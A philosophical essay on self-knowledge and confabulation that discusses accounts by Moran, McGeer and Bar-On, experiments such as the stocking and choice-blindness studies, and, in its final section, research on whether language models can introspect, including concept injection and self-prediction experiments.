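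Byrne first tries the rule "If doing something is the best option, believe that you want to do it." His own example shows that this fails. He imagines that a tedious man will refuse to publish Byrne's poetry unless Byrne has dinner with him at an Indian restaurant. Going is the best option, but Byrne doesn't want to go. So he replaces "best" with "desirable", in the sense of pleasant or delightful.

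Even the improved rule can give the wrong answer. In Byrne's example, he is lying miserably on the sofa and knows that a bike ride by the river would be lovely, but he doesn't want to go. He replies that people usually want what they think desirable, and that he wouldn't be fooled in this case anyway. He can see that he intends to stay where he is, even though staying has no merit, and he would get up if he really wanted to go cycling.

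Katherine has no such warning. There are good reasons to stop at one child, such as getting more sleep, so she cannot tell from her failure to act that she doesn't want a second. She might conclude that another child would be delightful and wrongly infer that she wants one.

She also has to find out whether another child would be delightful for her, and it is hard to see how she could do so without noticing how she feels when she imagines having one. Lawlor makes a similar point against Sydney Shoemaker, who suggested that a rational person who wants something will say yes to both "Shall I give you this?" and "Do you want this?" But if someone could offer Katherine another child, she would have to consult her imaginings before she answered.

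The outward-looking method is more promising for smaller desires. In *Knowing what you Want*, the philosopher Marcus asks how a starving man who cares only about having a delicious meal can find out what he wants by looking at the menu. The man can be mistaken, since he may regret his choice when it arrives. But he has hundreds of past dinners to judge by, far more experience than Katherine has from having one child.

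### Making up her mind

Richard Moran also thinks that Katherine should look outward, but to form a desire rather than discover one. On his account, she considers whether another child is worth wanting and makes up her mind based on her reasons. She then knows what she wants because she has settled the question. Even if she already had the desire, she in effect forms it anew.

Simon should defer to Katherine because the question is hers to settle. In a passage that McGeer quotes, Moran suggests that the main idea behind a person's authority may be that "it is his business what he thinks about something". Simon can argue with her about money and lost sleep, but he cannot make up her mind for her. She could still be wrong about what she wants if her desires failed to follow her reasons. A gambler, for example, may conclude that he has every reason to stop, announce that he no longer wants to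 gamble, and be gambling again within days.

Lawlor objects that Moran replaces the question of what Katherine wants with the question of what to want. Katherine can set aside whether she can afford another child and whether she likes the idea only because others expect it, and still ask whether she really wants one. She may even need the answer before she can decide what to do. The objection is convincing about desires but has less force against Moran's account of beliefs, because someone who has concluded from the evidence that the school is closed does not usually go on to wonder whether she really believes it.

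Finding out and deciding may not be entirely separate, though. The philosopher Derek Baker argues that when someone judges what she wants most, her judgement sometimes helps to make itself true. If Katherine says that she wants a second child more than going back to full-time work, she may be partly finding out what she wants and partly deciding it.

### The therapist's word

Moran's account is more persuasive about people who know their attitudes only secondhand. Ruth's father died when she was nine. Her therapist tells her that she feels betrayed by him, and she comes to agree because it would explain her dreams and her bad temper every June. But when she asks herself whether he betrayed her, she answers that of course he didn't, because he had a heart attack. She can tell a friend that she feels betrayed, but she cannot sincerely add that he betrayed her.

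Moran would say that Ruth is estranged from her feeling. He holds that unless a person can endorse or reject an attitude, and thereby affect what she feels, what she learns about it "may as well be about some other person". More evidence would not help, because even if Ruth could read her own mind as accurately as a telepath, her feeling still would not respond to anything she thought about her father.

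Katherine also relies on evidence, but she is not estranged from her desire as Ruth is from her feeling. When Katherine concludes that she wants another child, she starts to look forward to it and make plans, and she can say what attracts her to the idea. So relying on evidence is not enough to estrange someone from her attitude. Ruth is estranged because her feeling does not fit anything she believes about her father.

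Ruth seems to know how she feels, since she is right about it and has good grounds for thinking so, but something is still missing from her relation to the feeling. Lawlor concludes that one can know about a desire without endorsing it. Moran doesn't deny this, but he thinks such knowledge is not the ordinary kind. One practical difference between the two women is whom a doubter should question. If Simon doubts that Katherine wants another child, he should question Katherine herself, whereas if Ruth's brother doubts that Ruth feels betrayed, he should question her therapist, who may be as mistaken as Kate's was.

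Blame does not seem to require the ordinary kind of self-knowledge. If Ann knew of her spite only from a therapist, that would hardly excuse her for making further reports about Ben.

### Making the report come true

McGeer agrees with Moran that people have authority about their own minds because they shape them, not because they observe them well. But for McGeer, making up one's mind is often only the start. By saying "I want another child", Katherine commits herself to thinking and acting like someone who does. Simon will make plans based on what she says, so she keeps the baby clothes and stops talking about a job abroad. If he then finds her applying for the job, she can explain herself, apologise or take back what she said. She keeps her authority despite one lapse, as long as she is able and willing to bring her words and actions back into line.

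Katherine's report can then be right partly because she makes it right, and it would be wrong if she could not keep doing so. She might also keep up only the appearance of wanting a child, reading the books and painting the spare room while secretly hoping not to have one. McGeer counts feelings among the dispositions that make up a desire, so Katherine would not yet want a child. But she would find it harder to make herself feel enthusiastic than to paint a room.

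Moran would regard some of this as manipulation. He holds that someone who gives herself a desire through training, mental discipline or the help of friends has inflicted it on herself, and is passive towards it. McGeer thinks that sensible people have to manage themselves in this way. A trainee pilot may know that she should trust her instruments over her gut, but that under stress she might not. She would be wise to arrange for a buzzer or a co-pilot to remind her.

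Mr Farebrother, the vicar in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*, does something similar. He loves Mary Garth, but he has pleaded with her on behalf of young Fred Vincy, who loves her too. Mary will have Fred only if he gives up his idle ways. When Fred starts gambling again, part of Farebrother would like to say nothing and let him ruin his chances. He decides to help but does not trust himself to stick to it, so he tells Fred about the temptation. This warns Fred that he has a rival and makes it much harder for Farebrother to go back on his word.

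Farebrother falls short by Moran's standard because he treats his own character as a fact to work around. McGeer admires him for it, and contrasts him with Bulstrode, the banker in the same novel. Bulstrode has no trouble making up his mind. He asks himself what would serve God's cause, and his desires follow his answer. But he never notices that the answer always suits his need to be important. Over the years he becomes a liar and a cheat, and he finally stands by while a servant mismanages the care of a sick enemy. If he had been able to see himself from outside, he might have become suspicious of his own reasoning.

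Bulstrode is also an awkward case for Bilgrami. Few readers of *Middlemarch* would agree that Bulstrode's blindness to his ambition excuses him, or that he would be more to blame if he had been more honest with himself. Yet both conclusions follow if people are responsible only when they know the desires that move them.

Viewing oneself from the outside can also be a way to avoid responsibility. Fred tells Mary that he will never be good for anything unless she says she loves him, which makes his character her responsibility. McGeer concludes that a wise person makes up her mind but also watches for needs and moods that might be determining what she thinks. Even this doesn't guarantee good conduct, because she may learn to manage feelings she should have taken seriously. Some of the American soldiers who tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib may have had to overcome their revulsion to do it.

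Katherine could follow Farebrother's example and tell Simon, "I want another child, but I was tired of the idea by October last year, so ask me again in the autumn." She would be treating her desire as something to predict, and he would probably trust her more for it.

### Control and knowledge

Moran, McGeer, Burge and Bilgrami are all agentialists. They hold that people know their own beliefs and intentions in a special way because they are answerable for them. Gertler notes that agentialism can seem at first to change the subject from how people know their attitudes to how they shape them. Knowledge normally depends on the thing known. Katherine knows where her dog is only if her belief about where he is depends on where he is. But when she shapes an attitude, the attitude depends on her.

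An agentialist might reply that people often know what they have done because they did it. If Katherine paints the spare room yellow, she doesn't need to go back upstairs to know its colour. But she can rely on this only because paint usually matches its label. If she had painted at dusk from a mislabelled tin of green paint, she would have made the room green without knowing it.

Gertler thinks the first impression is mistaken, because agentialists do say what this knowledge rests on. Moran, for example, argues that rational thought would be impossible unless people had the right to assume that their reasons shape their beliefs. He thinks this also gives them the right to say what they believe by considering those reasons. Gertler objects instead that we can explain this knowledge without any special right. If a juror can drop a belief as soon as she sees that the evidence for it is weak,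 she can reliably infer from the weak evidence that she no longer has it. She may also have learned from experience that her beliefs usually follow the evidence, at least on matters that do not upset her.

Gertler claims to have shown only that opponents of agentialism can explain the facts that seemed to support it, not that agentialism is false. Ann's case is a more direct problem for agentialism, because if Ben may resent her spite, she is answerable for spite she does not know she has. Agentialists could reply that their view covers only attitudes that respond to a person's reasons. This would exclude Ann's spite, but then the responsiveness would explain how people know their attitudes, and answerability would add nothing to the explanation.

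### A sigh in words

Dorit Bar-On's account best fits cases where the speaker hasn't had to work anything out. Suppose Katherine is holding her sister's new baby and says, "Oh, I want another one!" This is an avowal, a sincere statement of her own state of mind. Bar-On compares avowals to winces and sighs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katherine's words come straight from her desire, without her first judging that she has it. Unlike a sigh, her words are true or false.

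Simon should presume that what Katherine says is true, just as he would presume that someone who winces is in pain. He can only describe her desire, not express it. It would be odd for him to ask whether she was sure that what she felt was a desire. But her words could still be false. A toddler who falls over may wail before he knows whether it hurts. Similarly, Katherine may say that she wants another baby because people say that when they are holding one, and then feel relieved to hand it back.

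Critics doubt that this account explains how Katherine knows what she wants. A dog's moan also comes straight from its pain, and we do not usually credit the dog with self-knowledge. Bar-On suggests that Katherine's desire could itself justify what she says, even if she has no evidence of that desire. That may be right, but the words "have another" may also have come straight from the desire, and Katherine did not know what to make of them. What she tells Simon months later results from a good deal of thought, so it is a poor example of an avowal in Bar-On's sense.

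### What Simon can conclude

The six accounts may not all be rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes pluralism, the view that people use different methods to find out about different states of mind. This is plausible, since Katherine does not seem to learn that she is thirsty the same way she learns that she wants a child. Accepting pluralism means giving up on a single explanation of self-knowledge, but such an explanation may not exist.

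Simon cannot tell from the words "I want another child" how Katherine came to say them. She may have drawn a conclusion, made a decision or let out a sigh, and in each case he would need different evidence to show that she was wrong. If she drew the conclusion to explain her daydreams, he can offer a better explanation of them. If she has made a decision, he would do better to see whether she sticks to it.

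| Account | What "I want another child" is evidence of | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner detection | A desire that her scanner has registered | Signs that the scanner is faulty, such as false reports of similar desires |
| Self-interpretation | A desire that explains her thoughts, feelings and behaviour | A better explanation, such as a wish to have her son as a baby again |
| Outward-looking method | Her belief that another child would be delightful, and so probably a desire for one | Signs that she sees the appeal but feels no pull, like the man on the sofa |
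| Making up one's mind | Her conclusion that another child is worth wanting | Signs that her desires do not follow her reasons |
| Self-regulation | A commitment to think and act like someone who wants another child | A lasting mismatch between her words and her conduct that she does nothing to put right |
| Expression | A desire that she is voicing as she speaks | Signs that the words came from something else, such as politeness or habit |

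## Identical stockings and switched photographs: experiments on how people explain their choices

Suppose Katherine tells Simon that she wants another child and, when he asks why, says that her son would like the company. Simon will probably believe her explanation as readily as he believed that she wanted a child, but psychologists have found more reason to doubt the explanation. People often seem to be wrong about why they chose or did something, even when they have nothing to hide.

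The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

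Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They suggest that shoppers are used to looking at everything before they choose, which favours whatever they see last.

### What a shopper can get wrong

Suppose that one of the shoppers, Linda, picks the pair on the right and says it is the sheerest. There are three things she might be wrong about:

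- **Her attitude:** what she believes or wants. Linda says she believes that the pair on the right is the best.
- **Her reason:** what she takes to support this attitude. Linda says it is the sheerness.
- **The cause of her choice:** whatever made her pick that pair and not another.

Linda is right that she believes the pair on the right is the best, although that belief is false. She is probably also wrong to deny that the pair's position helped cause her choice.

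It is harder to say whether she is wrong about her reason. Perhaps she looked longest at the last pair and chose it because it seemed sheerer to her. Sheerness would then be the reason on which she acted, and the pair's position would explain why it seemed sheerer. Or perhaps she just pointed, and thought of sheerness only when the interviewer asked. In that case she was confabulating, which means she sincerely gave a false explanation of her own behaviour. The experiment does not show which happened.

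*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Linda might be well aware of how she made up her mind without knowing what influenced her.

The necessity claim does not require her to know about the position either, because a position is neither a belief nor a desire. She knows that she wanted to name the best pair, that she believed it was the one on the right, and that this desire and belief led her to point. So the most famous experiment on this subject is weak evidence against Bilgrami's view.

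### The teacher's accent

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is more of a problem for him. They showed people one of two versions of an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. The teacher was warm and enthusiastic in one, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most people who saw the warm version found these features attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating.

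Both groups denied that their overall opinion of the teacher had affected how they rated his features. Those who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, saying that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

These people knew that they disliked the teacher and were wrong only about the effects of their dislike. The franker Ann, who admits her ill will towards Ben, makes the same mistake. The experiment therefore bears on the stronger reading of the necessity claim, which requires people to know which of their attitudes moved them. If one of these viewers had voted against hiring the teacher and said it was because of his accent, she would have been wrong about her motive, and he would have had something to resent.

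### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by remembering how they made it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have considered why people usually enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked had come. This resembles Peter Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others.

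To test the idea, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long file about someone applying to be a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect them.

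For ratings of intelligence, the correlation between the readers' reports and the real effects was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The guessers did just as well, with 0.98. For ratings of how likeable the applicant was, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the guessers did about as badly. The readers' reports seem to have been about as accurate as common sense in both cases.

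Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate explanation is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This standard is sensible, since a man who says he stopped because the light was red may only be repeating what everyone knows about traffic lights.

Their evidence has several weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge. They deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though they add that their predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. Position may have been only one of several causes, so Linda could have been right that something else mattered more. She may also have suspected that position played a part and denied it to avoid looking silly. Critics also objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental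 processes.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows her own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. They mainly challenge what people say about the causes of their responses, and in 2002 Wilson gave up part of that challenge. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses to the extent that the "conscious self" causes those responses, and that "the Nisbett and Wilson argument was wrong about such cases".

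This concession is important, but it leaves open how many such cases there are. When Nigel decides to cook eggplant parmigiana, checks the recipe and goes out for tomatoes, he presumably knows why he went. Ann also thought about her duty before she went to her employer, but those thoughts did not cause her to go, so the concession does not help her.

### Defending a face one did not choose

The stocking experiment cannot show that any particular shopper was wrong, because some people would have picked the pair on the right wherever they had looked first. A Swedish group found a way around this problem. Hall, Johansson and colleagues remark in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no research programme had continued its work. They offered their own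 method as a way to do so.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

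Participants noticed only 46 of these 354 switches, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. Participants were no better at noticing switches when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Most participants then explained why they had chosen a face they had not chosen. Someone who had picked a blonde might say he liked the dark hair of the woman in the switched photograph, which cannot have been his reason. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. But some explanations still fitted the original choice. A participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman might say he chose her because she smiled.

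Participants who failed to notice a switch were wrong about which face they had preferred a moment earlier, so the photograph experiment tests what people know about both a past attitude and their reasons for it. It is also much better evidence of confabulation than the stocking experiment, because we can tell that a particular person's explanation is false.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that we need evidence to think an explanation is truthful. This goes further than their results. The participants had been given false evidence about what they had chosen, which seldom happens in ordinary life, and people who confabulate in that situation may not usually do so. The experiment does show that people can confabulate without feeling any less sure of themselves, so Ann's confidence that she acted from duty is poor evidence that she did.

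### Arguing for the other side

People may not care much which of two strangers is prettier, so they might be harder to fool about morality. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a park a survey that asked how far they agreed with moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

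The survey was on a clipboard. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a strip of paper had come off and stuck to the back of the board, revealing new versions of two statements. "Forbidden" might now read "permitted", with the participant's rating unchanged beside it. Participants who had not given a neutral answer corrected slightly less than half of these reversals, and 69 per cent of them missed at least one. 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer in at least one case.

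People were more likely to notice a reversal if their original answer was extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral convictions in general were no more likely to notice one than anyone else.

One could object that these people had no real opinions to begin with. Hall and his co-authors reply that, in that case, half of Swedes have no opinions about the most prominent moral issues in the news. That conclusion is unattractive but perhaps not absurd, since many people can take a side on email surveillance without having thought about it for more than a minute.

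But even if the opinions were real, the participants may have been right about what they believed when they spoke. Suppose Erik marks that surveillance should be forbidden, reads that he thinks it should be permitted, and begins to explain why. He thinks about terrorists and finds the case for surveillance convincing. If someone now asks him what he believes, he can use the outward-looking method and truthfully answer that surveillance should be permitted. He is wrong about what he believed five minutes ago and why he believed it.

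This matters for responsibility because people usually have to answer for things they have already done. If Erik had signed a petition against surveillance that morning, he might give a false account of why he signed it and still be right about what he thinks now.

### Noticing without saying so

Other researchers have found choice blindness too. *This is the person you selected* (2014) describes an experiment by Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach in which two experimenters pretended to be tourists and talked to pedestrians. The pedestrians then tried to pick each of them out from a set of photographs. When the experimenters swapped the second photograph for one the pedestrian had not picked, 68.3 per cent did not notice immediately.

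However, the participants may have noticed more than they said. A participant who sees that the experimenter has handed her the wrong photograph may think it rude to say so, or may not care enough to. If she then makes up a reason for choosing it, she is being polite rather than confabulating, because she knows that her explanation is false.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments, with a total of 64 participants, that tested this possibility by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. A computer showed the wrong picture in eight of thirty trials. Participants' pupils widened when they saw the wrong picture, whether or not they said anything about it. When the experimenters explained the trick afterwards and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants also identified some they had not mentioned at the time. The paper concludes that people detect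 the switches but are reluctant to report them.

The memory test is better evidence for this conclusion than the pupil measurements are. A person's pupils might respond to a mismatch she is unaware of, so her explanation could still be sincere. The experiments were also small, and only eleven people in the first one provided pupil measurements for switches they neither reported nor remembered. It is also hard to believe that most of the people in the park were only being polite, since they could easily have said they had ticked the wrong box. Hall and his co-authors say that those who missed the reversals seemed surprised when they learned of the trick.

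In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*) found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have felt freer to complain, but they may also have trusted the experimenter less as a source of evidence about what they had chosen. Kate took her therapist's word about her own mind, and a participant's reason for believing that she chose a photograph may likewise be that a competent-looking scientist has just handed it to her. We can learn little from such a mistake about people who explain their choices without anyone's help.

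### A hundred choices between homes

Recent experiments that didn't interfere with people's choices give a more favourable picture of their self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to make a hundred choices, each between two imaginary homes. A table described each home by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature.

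The researchers then used statistical models to infer from people's choices how much weight they had actually given each feature. If a woman nearly always took the bigger home, even when its kitchen was terrible, she must have given size a lot of weight. People's ratings were remarkably accurate. The average correlation between the weights they reported and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third, in which people chose between real films.

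Around half of the participants in the studies of homes had considered only one feature, which is easy to report. But among the others, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and senior academics guessed lowest.

The experiments also met the standard that Nisbett and Wilson had set. Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. They may have relied on introspection, or on other knowledge about themselves, such as what they had disliked about their last flat. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference, partly because people with more experience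 of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

People knew less about how they had combined the features. Only 35 to 47 per cent correctly identified their overall method, such as counting the features on which one home was better. About 17 per cent would have been right by guessing.

These results bear more directly on the necessity claim than the stocking experiment does. The weight a person gives to a big kitchen is roughly how strongly her desire for one affects her choice, so participants were reporting which of their desires had influenced them, and they were usually about right. These results are the best evidence here that people can meet the claim's requirement, even on its stronger reading.

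But the task was easier than Ann's. The table listed all the features that might matter, the instructions told people to pay attention to how they chose, and wanting a big kitchen is nothing to be ashamed of. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less accurate when they have a motive not to notice something about themselves, such as a social bias. The results are also compatible with what happened in the shop, since someone could know exactly how much she cared about size and traffic without knowing that she tended to prefer whichever home was on the right.

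### The price of requiring causes

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people overheard what sounded like an epileptic fit in another room. The more people could hear it, the less likely each was to help. Latané and Darley asked the participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the participants kept saying it had not.

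Suppose Tom is one of these people. He stays in his chair, though he would have gone to help if he had been alone. He says he thought it was probably nothing serious. If people are responsible only when they know what caused them to act, Tom is not responsible for staying. But then hardly anyone would be responsible for anything, since every choice has some causes that the person does not know about.

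Bilgrami requires less than this, because he is concerned only with beliefs and desires. But Tom may have stayed in his chair because he believed somebody else would go and wanted to avoid a fuss. If so, and if his denial was sincere, he did not know that this belief and desire moved him. On the stronger reading of the necessity claim, he would not be to blame. This is hard to accept, since he knew someone might be in danger and that he could get up and look.

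Gertler cites Nisbett and Wilson when she warns that Bilgrami's view may leave people responsible for far fewer actions than we assume. The experiments support her warning but do not show how many fewer. Nisbett and Wilson looked for mistakes, while Morris and colleagues studied choices in which the possible reasons were printed on the screen. Nobody has taken a random sample of ordinary actions and compared people's explanations with their real motives, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

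Bilgrami could avoid the problem by requiring only that people know the reasons they endorse. Tom would then be responsible, because he can say why he thought it was reasonable to stay. So would Ann, who endorses her duty to her employer and can say so. But this requirement is so easy to meet that people could meet it by confabulating, as long as they believed in the reasons they came up with. It would also replace the necessity claim, which is about the beliefs and desires that led to the action.

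The experiments are less of a problem for the weaker reading of the claim, which requires only that people know they have these beliefs and desires. The viewers who disliked the teacher knew that they disliked him, and Linda knew which stockings she thought were best. But the weaker reading still treats the two Anns differently, and the experiments don't make that less odd.

### Why people don't just say "I don't know"

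Linda could have told the interviewer that she had no idea why she chose those stockings, or that they all looked the same. The philosopher Sophie Keeling finds it revealing that people offer reasons instead. In *Confabulation and Rational Obligations for Self-Knowledge* (2018), she argues that people are rationally obliged to be able to explain their attitudes by giving their reasons for holding them, and to know that those are their reasons. She thinks people confabulate because they want to have met this obligation.

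This would explain why people talk about sheerness and weave rather than habit or tiredness. It also fits the way people treat other states of mind. Linda can say "No idea" without embarrassment when a doctor asks why her elbow itches, but the same answer would sound terrible if her husband asked why she thinks their neighbour is a thief.

A simpler explanation is that survey respondents try to be helpful. Linda may have thought that "why" required an answer and given the first plausible one. Knowing whether people also invent reasons when nobody has asked for any would help decide between the two explanations. Ann seems to have done so, since she believed she was acting from duty before her friend said anything, but unlike Linda, she had her self-respect to protect.

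Keeling also thinks that confabulation gives us some reason to believe that people have special knowledge of their own reasons, though most philosophers take it as evidence against this. The idea has some appeal, since it would be strange for people to expect one another to know their reasons if they hardly ever could. But, as with Burge's norms of reason, an obligation to know does not ensure knowledge, and people who confabulate fail to meet that obligation.

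So even if Keeling's argument succeeds, it does not support the necessity claim. Ben could accept that Ann really believed in her sense of duty and still think she should have wondered why it had not troubled her when Carol paid a supplier twice.

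## A language model asked to report a change made inside it

The Swedish researchers knew that some of their participants' explanations were false because they had switched the photographs themselves. But, as Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, experimenters cannot put a thought into a person's head and then ask what he is thinking about. Researchers can do something like this with a language model, a program such as Claude that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue any text it receives.

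Asking a model about itself reveals little, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and it can produce convincing descriptions like theirs whatever is happening inside it. Even a true answer may not show self-knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for such programs, because its training taught it to say so. A self-report is grounded only if the state it describes causes it, which researchers can test by changing the state and checking whether the report changes.

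### Adding bread to the activations

A language model turns each word or part of a word in a text into a long list of numbers, then revises these lists in a series of steps called layers and uses the result to pick the next word. These numbers, called activations, change with each new text, while the model's weights are set during training and normally stay the same between conversations.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used activations to add a concept to a conversation that had nothing to do with it:

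1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it answers.
2. Do the same with many other words and subtract their average. What remains is a pattern of numbers particular to bread.
3. Start a new conversation and add this pattern to the activations at the same layer.

If h is the original list of numbers, v is the pattern for bread and α is the strength of the injection, the model continues its calculations with h + αv instead of h. The text of the conversation stays the same.

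In the new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with fifty concepts. The best, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when the injection had the right strength and came about two thirds of the way through the layers. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 therefore missed most injections, but the lack of false alarms indicates that they weren't guessing. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did give many false alarms.

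Many of the failures were strange. After an injection of "ocean", a model denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean remained calm. After a strong injection of "vegetables", one answered that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

To check whether the injections just made the models more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not answer yes more often. The successful answers still contained details that nobody could check, such as Opus 4.1's description of an injected thought as "overly intense". Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulated.

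Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the switched photographs. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the activations from just before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. Many of the Swedish participants lacked this kind of self-knowledge, but it also gave Lindsey a way to make the model claim a word it had not chosen.

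### Four criteria

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness of a state if its description of the state meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state.
- **Internality:** this dependence does not run through text the model has already produced. A model that has mentioned the sea three times could infer from its own words that the sea is on its mind.
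- **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not just turn the state into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to understand. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual words, "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The answer is true, but the model may not have represented that it was thinking about love until it finished the sentence. In that case, it had a first-order state but no second-order state, in the terms used for Nigel's beliefs.

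Concept injection tests the first three criteria fairly directly. Lindsey knows which concept is present, can compare trials with and without it, and counts only answers that report the thought before naming it. The evidence for the fourth criterion is indirect. When the model answers "Yes, I detect an injected thought", something in it must presumably have registered that its state was unusual, because the answer does more than put the concept "bread" into words. Lindsey accepts that this inference falls short of finding the internal representation itself.

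The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* explains why accuracy and grounding are not enough for introspection. A thermometer's reading is accurate and depends on the state of its sensor, but nobody thinks thermometers introspect.

### Models that predict their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used a test that did not require access to activations. They asked models to predict a feature of the answer they would give to a prompt. For example, what would be the second letter of the model's answer if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount"? If the model would answer "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u".

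They trained Llama 3.1 70B, a model made by Meta, on examples of its own behaviour. Then they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of questions, Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama did, scoring 49.4 per cent to Llama's 36.6 per cent. Training a model on more examples of the other's behaviour hardly improved its predictions.

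Next, they trained GPT-4o on a thousand answers from a Claude model. This changed how GPT-4o answered, but the training included no new examples of predictions. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model makes these predictions by starting to work out the answer and then reading off the second letter. If so, this resembles the outward-looking method, since the model answers a question about itself by considering the question about mountains. An outsider cannot do this as well as the model can, so the model has a kind of privileged access, but it does not need to represent its own state.

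*Looking Inward* also reports failures. The models could not predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged with "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability, then asked the model which was better. If a model has privileged access to its own linguistic judgements, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

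Song and colleagues tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. Similar models make similar judgements, so the researchers included some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. After accounting for similarity, they found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The same was true when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was a random string of words with no right continuation.

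These results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues found that models without such training did about as badly as if they had always guessed the most common answer. But Song and colleagues object that Binder's group did not control for how similar the models were. Llama may predict Llama better than GPT-4o does because it is more similar to Llama, just as a woman's twin sister might predict her better than a stranger would. The experiment with changed behaviour is some evidence against this, though the extra training might have shifted the model's answers and its predictions independently.

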